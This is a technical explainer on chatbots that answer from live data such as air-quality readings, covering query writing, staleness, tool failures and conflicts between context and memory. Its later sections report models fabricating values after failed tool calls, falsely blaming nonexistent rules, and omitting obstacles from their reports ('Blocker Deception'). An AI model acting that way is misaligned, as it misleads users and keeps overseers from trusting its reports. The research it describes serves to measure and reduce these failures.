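The `get_air_quality` tool from the earlier example takes a place and a pollutant and returns the latest reading, so it can't answer a question about this morning. The developer could add a function that takes a station, a pollutant, a start time, an end time and a statistic. Ordinary software can then check that the station exists and the end time isn't in the future, and it can convert local time to UTC consistently. The model might still choose the average when the parent cares about the peak, but it has to put "mean" or "maximum" in a named field, which software can show to the user.

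The drawback is that people can ask only the questions the developer foresaw. "Which mornings this term were worse than today?" needs another function, and the list of functions soon grows long. Most early text-to-SQL systems had the same limitation because they relied on fixed query structures and hand-written grammars, according to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). DataGemma's query templates were a recent version of this approach.

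A model that writes its own queries can answer the question about the term, but it has far more ways to go wrong. For each query, it must find the right columns, join the right tables and convert the time correctly. It must also match the user's words to the names in the database. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) cites a test of queries for Jira, a program for tracking work tasks. Models writing a query in one attempt got over 90% right when the request was worded literally and under 30% when it was paraphrased.

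Searching by text similarity avoids the need to write a query, but it works poorly for time-stamped numbers. "This morning" has no words in common with `2026-06-12T07:00:00Z`, and one day's record looks much like the next. The search also returns only the few closest records, while an average needs every reading from the period. If it found five of the six morning readings and missed the one for eight o'clock, the average would drop from 30 to 23.6. A database treats times as quantities, so it can select exactly the readings between two times. Text search is still useful for smaller jobs, such as finding the database's name for nitrogen dioxide, `no2_conc`.

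### SAGE, a sleep assistant that writes queries

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe an assistant that answers questions over WhatsApp about a user's sleep and activity. The data come from a sensor under the mattress and a watch. Software converts the timestamps to the user's time zone and stores the data in tables. The assistant, which uses commercial models such as GPT-5.2, sorts each message into one of three categories:

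- For "chat", such as a question about why regular bedtimes matter, the model answers from its parametric knowledge.
- For "data", it writes a query in Kusto Query Language (KQL), the database runs it, and the model explains the result. When asked about last night's deep sleep, the assistant replies with the stored value, 1 hour and 15 minutes. If there are no records for the period, it tells the user so.
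- For "unsupported", such as a question about coffee, which no sensor tracks, it explains that it doesn't have the data.

The database does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't have to average a month of nightly data. For its unprompted alerts, SAGE uses queries that the developers wrote in advance, because generating new ones each day would add cost and instability. It generates queries only for questions the developers don't know beforehand.

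Lee and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 questions in each of three groups: simple lookups, comparisons, and requests for missing data. They checked whether the query ran, whether it matched the user's intent, whether the result was correct, and whether the reply reported it faithfully. They report 100% on all four measures for simple lookups and "most" comparisons, but give no overall accuracy figure. A language model wrote the test questions from examples, so they may be tidier than what people type into WhatsApp. They also left out chat and unsupported questions, so the test doesn't show how well the assistant sorts messages into categories.

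When asked to compare this week with last week, SAGE's model sometimes combined the data before filtering by date, and the query didn't run. For "this week", it sometimes chose a date range that extended into the future. When the mattress sensor and the watch both recorded the same measure, the query combined the duplicates. Queries with either of these last two errors can still run and return a believable number. The researchers plan to add explicit rules for dates and for which device takes priority, which would move these decisions from the model into ordinary software. SAGE also has limited ability to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

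### How often current models write a correct query

Two recent benchmarks test how well models query databases built for time-stamped readings. *TQTS-Bench* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) has 6,125 questions covering 97 databases and 23 query languages. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 49.0% correct, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 46.4%. People, tested on a tenth of the questions, got 87.3% right. *TSSDA* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, November 2026) introduced TERN, a benchmark based on 32 industrial datasets. GPT-6.1 Sol got 49.0% right on TERN, ranging from 69% on basic queries to 31% on analytical ones. Neither benchmark includes results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

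TERN also reports that 77.9% of GPT-6.1 Sol's queries ran, so about 37% of the queries that ran returned a wrong result. For analytical queries, the share was 48%. In one faulty query, the model left out a unit conversion that the database description implied.

Unfamiliar query languages cause some of these errors. Lyu and colleagues examined wrong answers from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker model that scored 22.5%. Three-quarters of them contained mistakes in the query language, 61% involved misunderstanding the question, most often a part about time, and many had both problems. When the researchers moved the data for the failed questions into an ordinary SQL database, the model got 32% of them right. They conclude that the query languages caused the failures, rather than the difficulty of the questions, which seems too strong when about two-thirds of the answers were still wrong. Even so, a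 developer who can choose the database has some reason to prefer one that uses standard SQL. Lee and colleagues chose KQL for SAGE partly because they think its step-by-step structure suits language models better, but they didn't compare it with SQL.

Training on the language also helps. On TERN, the fairly small Qwen3.8-27B went from 5% to 50% after training on the benchmark's own examples, slightly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

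Scores are much higher on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, which tests questions about large company databases. By May 2026, the best system on its Snowflake version had reached 90.3%. The software around a model greatly affects scores there. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.8% with the lab's own basic agent and 61.4% with one from the company Meituan.

But the answer keys of such benchmarks are often wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples they could check, and in 52.8% of a widely used part of another benchmark, BIRD. One question asked for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The official query swapped the two numbers, so it looked up a place in north-western Ukraine. XLANG Lab has updated its answer key since the version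 Jin and Zhu checked, so their error rate may not apply to the 2026 scores.

Silent choices between interpretations also distort the scores. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid interpretations, Xu and colleagues found that accepting either one raised accuracy from 25% to 57%. Some failures on TERN and TQTS-Bench may also be reasonable interpretations that differ from the answer key. Such cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap on TQTS-Bench, since people scored 87%.

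### Finding the right entry in a patient's record

Hospitals commonly exchange patient data in a format called FHIR, which has its own query language, FHIRPath. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions from real hospital records. The model either fetched the relevant records and read them, or wrote a query without seeing them. The tests used small OpenAI models that are now old, and the best result was 42%, from GPT-4.1 mini reading the records. With o4-mini, reading took about 630,000 tokens per question, compared with 1,600 for writing a query.

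The researchers argue that queries are safer because software can check them before running them, but in their tests, writing queries seems to have replaced many obvious failures with less obvious ones. On questions in clinicians' language, o4-mini answered 33% correctly and 31% incorrectly when it read the records, and failed outright on the other 36%, usually because the records were too long. When it wrote queries, it answered 35% correctly, produced an invalid query for 9%, and ran a valid query but got the wrong result for 56%. Some of those wrong results were empty, which a user would notice. Training helped here too, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 27% to 79% on new wordings of familiar questions.

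Many of the errors involve the meaning of a question or the dates it covers. A patient who asks how often they took potassium chloride in hospital wants a count of the doses given, but the models had trouble telling those records from prescriptions. Another question covered the period "until last year", and the model wrote an otherwise correct query that ran to the end of the current year, so it returned a prescription from the wrong year. For some of the trained models, date mistakes like this made up as much as 30% of errors.

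A single word can determine whether a search finds anything. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues at Oracle (2026) asked models, for example, whether a patient had received a vaccine during their most recent completed visit. FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", so a search for "completed" finds nothing. When the researchers added a note explaining this, strict success, which requires the right answer, the right citations and a complete search, rose from 40.7% to 51.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a repeat with new simulated patients, GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 35.9% to 80.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear change.

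However, when the record lacked the evidence, the note reduced Luna's rate of correctly reporting this from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the note, Luna had often failed to find the visit and concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which happened to be right. With the note, it found the visit every time but often misread it. A developer who looked only at final answers would have mistaken the earlier failed searches for caution.

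Explaining one status code had not been enough, but the models did better when the researchers told them how to interpret every status. In a separate test on edited records of 74 real patients, these rules raised strict success from about 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. They also increased the number of cases in which the two models recognised missing evidence from one of 296 to all 296.

### Approved definitions

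Companies write down such rules in a *semantic layer*, a description of what each business term means and how to calculate it from the database. It might state that "inventory" means the latest daily count, not a sum over time. For Eastbrook, it could define "this morning" as 06:00 to 12:00 local time and "how bad" as the highest hourly average.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) compared four systems, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 questions about invented car-dealership data. One received only the *schema*, the list of tables and columns. Another searched for the relevant parts of the schema. A third received approved definitions. The full system, also called GROUND, also received approved ways to join tables, rules for dates and ambiguous terms, and the user's access permissions. Software checked each of its queries and, if a query broke a rule, let it try again up to three times.

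| System | Correct results | Missing filter | Wrong unit of counting | Unapproved join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 0% | 78% | 15% | 12% |
| Schema search | 0% | 53% | 15% | 7% |
| Definitions only | 50% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The share of questions with any measured error was 79%, 54%, 40% and 0%. Breaches of access permissions account for most of the 40%. The zeros in the "correct results" column are less surprising than they look, because "service revenue" was supposed to include only closed retail orders from active dealers, and a new human analyst given only the schema would also have got it wrong.

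Only GROUND could retry, so its lead over the other systems may reflect second attempts as well as better information. Of the 82 questions that needed a query, GROUND answered 78 correctly, and the system with definitions only answered 41. GROUND revised only nine queries, so retries can explain at most nine of the 37 extra correct answers. The remaining answers, at least 28, presumably came from the additional rules and permissions. The zero error rates also need some caution, because the same checks triggered the retries and scored the results.

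Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, better isolate the effect of definitions. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 one attempt at each of 100 questions about retail data, and changed only whether the model received a short document of definitions. The document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points, to about 68% for each model, which still left almost a third of the answers wrong. The researchers work for Cube, which sells semantic-layer software, but the comparison is fair.

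The benefit varies a lot between databases. When Pillai repeated the comparison on 40 questions about real vehicle-safety data, with answers written by hand, definitions alone raised accuracy only from 65% to 68%, while GROUND answered all 40 correctly. Definitions probably help most where an organisation's rules differ from what an outsider would guess.

They also can't cover every request. One question in a harder set asked for a year-on-year change that had no approved definition. GROUND was supposed to decline, but Opus 4.8 invented a formula in all three runs. Software can check that a query follows a rule, but the model still had to recognise when no rule applied.

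### Showing the interpretation, and when to ask

Three of GROUND's wrong answers came from questions that didn't mention a year. The answer key was based on 2025, while the system used the current year to date. Both interpretations are reasonable, and a user who could see the dates would have spotted the difference at once.

A chatbot can show how it interpreted a question by putting its interpretation next to the number: "PM2.5 at Eastbrook Park, highest hourly average, 06:00–12:00 local time: 62 µg/m³." It is better for software to produce this line from the query than for the model to write it, because the model's description may not match the actual query. With a fixed function, the software only has to print the fields. Free queries are harder to describe, but Xu and colleagues wrote a program for their tests that describes each of their generated SQL queries exactly in words. A shortened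 version of these descriptions could also serve users.

If the term is ambiguous and the interpretations give different results, the chatbot can ask which one the user means. To make the question easier to answer, *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) has the software first run a query for each plausible interpretation and then write a question that shows how the results differ. The parent in Eastbrook might see, "Do you want the morning's average, 30, or its worst hour, 62?"

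Xu and colleagues found that when a request has several possible interpretations, answering all of them in one reply often works better than asking the user which one they meant. Their method first decides whether a request has more than one interpretation, then answers each one separately. It covered every interpretation in a larger share of these requests than giving a single answer did, by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it also needed 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a question first.

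This works for one or two open choices. Two possible pollutants, two stations and two statistics already produce eight answers, so the chatbot needs approved defaults for most choices and should ask only about those that could change the decision. On a clean day, when the average at Eastbrook Park is 6 and the worst hour is 9, it can give either number, labeled, without asking the parent which one they meant.

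## Handling readings that are old, missing or faulty

A correct query can still return a value that is too old, covers only part of the period, or comes from a faulty sensor. Suppose a runner in Eastbrook asks at 07:10 whether the air will be good enough for a run at 07:30. The latest reading is 30 µg/m³, which is 5 µg/m³ below the limit in the guidance note.

### Measured, fetched, acted on

The station measured the air at 07:00, the software fetched the reading at 07:10, and the runner will breathe the air from 07:30. Developers can easily confuse the time of measurement with the time of fetching. A value fetched a second ago may be hours old if the station has stopped reporting and the service keeps returning its last reading. The reading also keeps ageing after the chatbot answers.

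*Staleness* is the state of a reading too old for the decision it is meant to inform, so no single age makes a reading stale. A simple expiry rule divides the distance to the decision threshold by the fastest plausible rate of change:

$$T = \frac{|L - x|}{r}$$

Here x is the reading, L is the limit and r is the rate. The runner's reading is 5 units from the limit. If pollution in Eastbrook can rise by up to 15 units an hour, the reading stays valid for 20 minutes. That time is counted from when the station measures the air, so the reading expires at 07:20, ten minutes before the run. A reading of 5 µg/m³ would last two hours.

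Choosing r is the hard part. On the June morning in the earlier example, the hourly average rose from 34 to 62, so 15 units an hour would have been too low. At 28 units an hour, the runner's reading would expire after about 11 minutes. A developer can take r from the station's history, but a rate that covers the worst hour on record will make many readings expire while they are still accurate enough to use. The rule shouldn't apply when someone only wants to know the latest figure, which the chatbot can give with the time of measurement.

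Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe the same problem in terms of probability. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is

$$P = e^{-\lambda(t_d - t_v)}\, e^{-\lambda(t_a - t_d)}$$

where t_v is when someone last verified the fact, t_d is when the model decides and t_a is when the user acts. Better retrieval can bring the first factor close to 1 but can't change the second. If λ is 0.1 per hour and the user acts three hours after getting the answer, the chance is at most 74%, however fresh the data were. A constant rate is a crude assumption for air pollution, since a reading far below the limit is much less likely to cross it soon than one just below.

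The second factor matters most when the user acts much later. In one of the paper's invented cases, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the electricity company announces that works will cut power to the district from 19:50. The choice was right at 13:05, and only later news could show that it had become wrong.

The researchers tested this on 75 invented decisions, 48 of which later news should have changed. Without that news, all three models were right 36% of the time, the share of decisions that didn't need changing. When software matched incoming news to the text of each decision, GPT-6.1 Sol got 98.7% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 97.3%. The older Qwen3-235B got 85.3%, partly because it abandoned good plans over disruptions that would start after the activity had ended. A rule that dropped such news raised its score to 92.0%.

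A chatbot for runners could use the same approach. Software would store the planned start time, fetch a new reading shortly before it, and send a message if air quality had crossed the limit. The message must arrive early enough for the user to change plans.

### What TicToc found about elapsed time

A developer could instead let the model decide whether an earlier reading is still good enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models make that decision. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each conversation, the assistant has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that depends on the result. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from the researchers' examples, and the researchers removed faulty conversations with the help of another model.

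Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The waits depend on how fast the information changes, and the table gives their averages.

| Information | Example | Short wait | Medium wait | Long wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time | Pollution from a monitored site | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
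| Changes fast | Vital signs in intensive care | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

For each of the 5,592 cases, at least five people judged whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer from what it already had. They could also choose between two options for being unsure. The researchers kept only the 3,016 cases on which the judges clearly agreed, so the test leaves out the borderline cases, which were 46% of the total.

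The main score is the *normalized alignment rate* (NAR):

$$\text{NAR} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

When people wanted a new call, TP counts the cases in which the model made one and FN counts the cases in which it didn't. When people wanted a direct answer, TN counts the cases in which the model made no call and FP counts the cases in which it made one. A model that always calls the tool scores 100% on the first fraction and 0% on the second, so its NAR is 50%, the same as guessing at random.

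Without time stamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a time stamp on every message, some OpenAI models and larger Qwen models improved, but none exceeded 65%. Most models just called tools more often, including when people thought it unnecessary. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so the number of messages seems to have influenced them as well as the time. Most models didn't improve even when told the elapsed time, and the rest gained at most four points, so subtracting one time from another was not the main difficulty. The Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering mentioned an actual time stamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

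A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples, such as soil that can't dry out in five minutes but will in four days, substantially helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Further training worked better. The researchers used 50 of the scenarios to train five small open models to prefer the action that people had chosen, then tested the models on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so what they learned carried over to new kinds of information.

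The models in TicToc are now old, and newer ones have given mixed results on related tests. GPT-6.1 Sol handled the timing of later news very well in Merimi and colleagues' experiment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse when *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) replaced current tool results with outdated ones. It passed five of ten tests, and the other four set-ups each passed between four and six. In one test, the user asked for India's latest population figure, and the tool returned 1.21 billion with the year 2011. Three set-ups presented this figure as current. DeepSeek said it was old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion.

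For live readings, though, a developer doesn't need to rely on the model's judgment. TicToc gives equal weight to needless calls and missed ones, but a needless call to an air-quality service usually takes only a second or so, while a missed one could lead someone to go running in smoke. Software can fetch the reading every time, or apply the expiry rule if calls are slow or expensive. *ChronoState* (2026) also has the system supply the elapsed time, as a number that reaches the model outside the visible prompt.

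### Stored copies

Fetching again doesn't help if the software returns a stored copy. Developers often keep tool results in a *cache*, a temporary store, to save time and money. *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that an encyclopedia lookup may stay valid for weeks while a sensor reading may expire in seconds, so no single storage time works for all tools.

Some caches also reuse an answer when a new question closely resembles an old one. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) explains why this is risky for industrial equipment. A question about the status of a work order has the same wording before and after someone closes the order. Questions about Chiller 6 and Chiller 9 are almost as alike, but they need different data. "Last week" refers to different days depending on when someone asks. A safer cache would match the exact station,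 pollutant and dates, and store each value with its original measurement time.

### When a call fails

If a tool call times out or returns nothing, the model may report the problem, reuse an old value or invent one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do when the tool never returns a usable value. The questions are about fictional records, such as bank accounts, blood results and sensor readings, so the model couldn't know the answers from training. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on what the tool returned.

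The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented a value that the data didn't support, or declined to answer and gave a false reason. Across 688 questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, and the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
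| Outdated or expired data | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 0.0% |

In the first six cases the tool also returned the status "ok", while in the last two it returned an error. The model reliably disclosed failures when the tool returned an error, but was much less reliable when the status was "ok". The 45.3% probably overstates the danger to users, because it includes answers that repeated "[REDACTED]" as if it were the value, and few users would mistake that text for real data such as a bank balance.

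An empty result can be misleading. If a chatbot requests pollution alerts for Eastbrook and gets an empty list, there may be no alerts, or the alert service may have stopped working. In Mazumder and Lia's tests of unexplained empty results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed nine of ten tests, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B passed only one each.

Models also sometimes blame a rule that doesn't exist. For example, an assistant with access to account balances may reply that it isn't allowed to see them. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tests four models for such refusals by giving them empty or incomplete responses that appear valid. Sethi and colleagues found that these refusals were rare, at most 1.7% of answers. They warn that a grader who doesn't know what a tool can do may mistake a truthful refusal for a false one.

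### Partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models longer tasks with real files and databases, then introduced faults. Two of the models were from the Llama 3.1 family, and the others were DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task had another route to the answer, so a model could recover. The models recovered and answered correctly in 45.6% of 2,100 runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%. The researchers call this last group fabrication, though it would also include ordinary mistakes.

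Partial data led to the most fabrication, in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. Sethi and colleagues found cut-off data to be among the least harmful failures, but their tests removed the one value the user wanted, so the gap was obvious. When a table is missing half its rows, the model can still add up the rest, and the total doesn't show that any are missing.

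The models rarely checked partial or malformed data, repeating the faulty call at most once in 91% of those runs. Telling them not to make up values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but fabrication with partial data went from 38% to 40%, probably because the instruction doesn't help when a model has failed to detect the missing rows. When the researchers removed the models' written reasoning, fabrication with partial data rose to 52%.

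Newer models still leave problems out of their reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "Blocker Deception". The tests used work tasks rather than questions about readings, but a missing reading is the same kind of obstacle, so developers should test whether even a leading model reports one.

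### Repairs that match the fault

A retry can fix a timeout, but it doesn't help with outdated data because the second call returns the same outdated value. With automatic retries, Llama 3.3 70B went from passing three of Mazumder and Lia's ten timeout tests to passing all ten, while its passes on outdated data fell from four to three.

To handle unusable results, Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before each answer and gave it a list of what counts as failure. This reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Ordinary software can also read the line and block the answer if it says "FAILED". The researchers found that the standard prompts of nine software kits for building AI agents had no instructions for when a tool fails, so many developers could probably benefit from adding such a line. But every question in the test had unusable data, so the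 test didn't measure how often the line would make a model reject a good reading.

Kaynar and colleagues added a second model to supervise the first, along with code that recalculated totals and checked whether the main figures in an answer appeared in the tool's output. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only to 32.1%, and the code checks gave no improvement without the supervisor's check of the final answer, because an answer calculated from incomplete data still matches that data.

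Software therefore has to check the data before the model sees it. If a request for yesterday's hourly readings returns only 12 rows, the software can detect that 12 are missing. US rules for fine particles generally require at least 18 of the 24 hourly values for a valid daily average. Even then, the gaps may not be random, because a storm or fire that worsens the air can also cut the power to a sensor.

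### When the sensor is wrong

Complete, recent data can still be inaccurate. Sensors *drift*: their response to the same conditions slowly changes as they age or collect dirt. If a sensor reads 0.5 µg/m³ higher each month, after a year it will report 36 µg/m³ when the true value is 30, wrongly putting the air over the runner's limit. *Calibration* compares a sensor with a trusted instrument and corrects the difference, but the correction becomes less reliable as the sensor keeps drifting.

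Low-cost air sensors can be inaccurate even when they are working normally. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data collected with the PurpleAir sensor*, compared these popular sensors with official monitors at the same sites in 16 US states. The raw readings were about 40% too high in most of the country. The researchers found that a simple formula removed much of the error:

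$$\text{corrected} = 0.524 \times \text{raw} - 0.0862 \times \text{humidity} + 5.75$$

At 50% humidity, the correction lowers a raw reading of 50 µg/m³ to about 28, which is enough to change the advice to the runner. The correction reduced the typical error in daily averages from 8 to 3 µg/m³, but that is still a third of the average concentration in the study, and hourly readings usually vary more. If a chatbot receives "50" without any indication of whether the reading has been corrected, it can't tell whether the air is above or below the limit.

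Official statistics can change after publication. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. A month later it revised the figure to 14,000, and a month after that to a loss of 13,000. Such revisions happen because the agency publishes early estimates before all the employers have replied. A chatbot should describe such a figure as provisional and give its publication date, so that someone who later sees a different number can understand why.

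### Records and rules

A better record for the runner would carry this information with the value:

```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "pollutant": "PM2.5",
  "value": 30,
  "unit": "µg/m³",
  "uncertainty": 3,
  "averaging_period": "1 hour",
  "station": "Eastbrook Park",
  "observed_at": "2026-12-05T07:00:00Z",
  "fetched_at": "2026-12-05T07:10:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-05T07:08:00Z",
  "quality_flag": "provisional",
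  "last_calibrated": "2026-09-14"
}
```

The *quality flag* is a label from the data provider, such as "valid", "provisional" or "invalid". The service must document whether `observed_at` marks the start or the end of the hour, because confusing the two makes a reading seem an hour newer or older than it is.

The software calculates `valid_until` for this user's limit. The true value could be as high as 33, only 2 units below the limit, so the reading is valid for eight minutes instead of 20. The reading had already expired when the software fetched it at 07:10.

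Ordinary software can then enforce rules like these before the model writes anything:

| What the software finds | What it gives the model |
|---|---|
| The call fails or times out | After one or two retries, the status "failed" and no value |
| An empty result, or a missing-data code such as −999 | The status "no data", never a zero |
| Too few readings for the period | The number received and no average |
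| A reading that will expire before the user acts | The value and its time, marked as too old to compare with the limit |
| An "invalid" flag | The reason, without the value |
| A "provisional" flag | The value, with a label that must appear in the answer |
| An uncertainty range that includes the limit | The value, marked as too close to the limit to decide |

There is some evidence that announcing a fault this way helps. In one experiment, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place but replaced misleading partial data with a statement that the data were unavailable. Fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0%, and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%, presumably because the statement led models to look for another source. For DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% to zero.

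Rules about surprising values need more care. A rule that rejects any rise of more than 15 units in an hour would catch some broken sensors, but it would also reject the first reading after smoke reaches the town. It is safer to keep such a reading, flag it, and compare it with nearby stations. This comparison could also catch a clogged sensor like the one described earlier, but not a fault that affects every station or someone falsifying all the readings.

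The expiry rule can also show that a data source isn't good enough for a decision. The Eastbrook Park station reports once an hour. With an uncertainty of 3 µg/m³ and a possible change of 15 µg/m³ an hour, a reading has to be at least 18 µg/m³ from the limit to stay usable until the next one. If a reading is between 17 and 53 µg/m³, then for part of the hour the chatbot can't say which side of the limit the air is on. It can still tell the runner that the 07:00 reading was 30, that this is too close to the limit to be sure about 07:30, and that the next reading is due at 08:00.

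## Making the answer match the retrieved values

A model can report values wrongly even when the query was right, the data are sound, and the correct values are in its context. The examples in this table come from the June morning at Eastbrook Park and a few other invented readings.

| What the data contain | What the answer states | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 62 µg/m³ at 08:00 | "about 20 µg/m³" | The model gave a typical value for a summer morning |
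| 34 at 07:00 and 62 at 08:00 | "34 µg/m³ at 08:00" | It read the wrong row |
| 35.4 µg/m³, with a limit of 35 | "35 µg/m³, so not above the limit" | Rounding hid a reading above the limit |
| Blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L | "5.5 mg/dL" | It changed the unit but not the number, which should be about 99 |
| Six hourly readings that average 30 | "an average of 33 µg/m³" | It made a mistake in the arithmetic |

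Careful reading and correct arithmetic would prevent most of these errors, but the model could still replace 62 with a typical value because it has two candidate answers, one in its context and one learned in training. Researchers call this a *context-memory conflict*.

### ClashEval: when memory and data disagree

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how six models handled conflicts between their memory and retrieved text. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, recent news, years, names and places, each based on an excerpt that contained the answer. Every model answered once from memory and once with the excerpt. The researchers then altered the answer in the excerpt and asked again. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with similar or absurd ones.

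One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. Its answer then depended on the excerpt:

| Dose in the excerpt | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

The correct excerpt fixed the model's mistake, and the absurd dose of 300 mg had no effect. But the model also accepted 45 mg, a wrong but believable dose. Across the dataset, models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they had been in that answer.

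GPT-4o switched to a wrong value in the excerpt in 61% of cases where its own memory was right, compared with 31% for the Claude Opus model of that time. Both models used the excerpt about 90% of the time when it was right and their memory was wrong.

The results with unaltered excerpts matter more for a chatbot with sound data. GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly with these excerpts, up from 47% from memory. Its accuracy on recent news rose from 9% to 97%. On drug doses it reached only 86%, even though the excerpts contained the correct dose. Conflicting information from training may explain some of the errors, but a page about a drug often lists several doses, and the model may have picked the wrong one. Live readings are more like the news questions than the drug questions.

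### What newer models do

Newer models seem to follow a single document even more readily. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 98%. The models had no second source and no warning. They had answered only 46–62% of the questions correctly from memory, so in many cases they had no correct answer to give instead.

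The models followed the false sentence less often if they had already given their own answer. When the false sentence contradicted that answer in the user's next message, Claude followed it 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. For the best-known subjects, both rates were just over 70%.

Something similar could happen in a long conversation about live data. If a chatbot tells the runner in Eastbrook that the air is at 30 µg/m³ and fetches a reading of 62 an hour later, its earlier answer is still in the context. Attaching a time to every value should help, because 30 at 07:00 and 62 at 08:00 don't contradict each other.

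Instructions had a much larger effect. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only the document, they followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence in 6% of cases and Claude in 8%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed it in 71%. A developer who wants the model to report a reading should therefore tell it to take the value only from the supplied data.

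That instruction is not fully reliable, though. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with passages that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that matched its beliefs. In one implausible passage, a dance party had caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Few sensor records are that absurd, but a reading of 400 µg/m³ from a normally clean street may also look implausible to a model.

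GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring the passage too. When it had to answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89% with an agreeing passage to 34% with a plausible but contradictory one. Conflict had little effect when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. This suggests having the model copy the reading exactly before writing anything else about it.

According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are least likely to replace a remembered answer with the one in their context when the fact changes over time. This is a problem for a chatbot that reports, say, a central bank's policy rate. The experiments predate current models, so a developer should test this on the model they plan to use.

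### The cost of making a model sceptical

A model that always relies on its context will repeat bad data, and recent models often do. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 with corrupted search results, and all four repeated the false answer about half the time. Several other models did so on 49–60% of the questions they could answer correctly without the tool.

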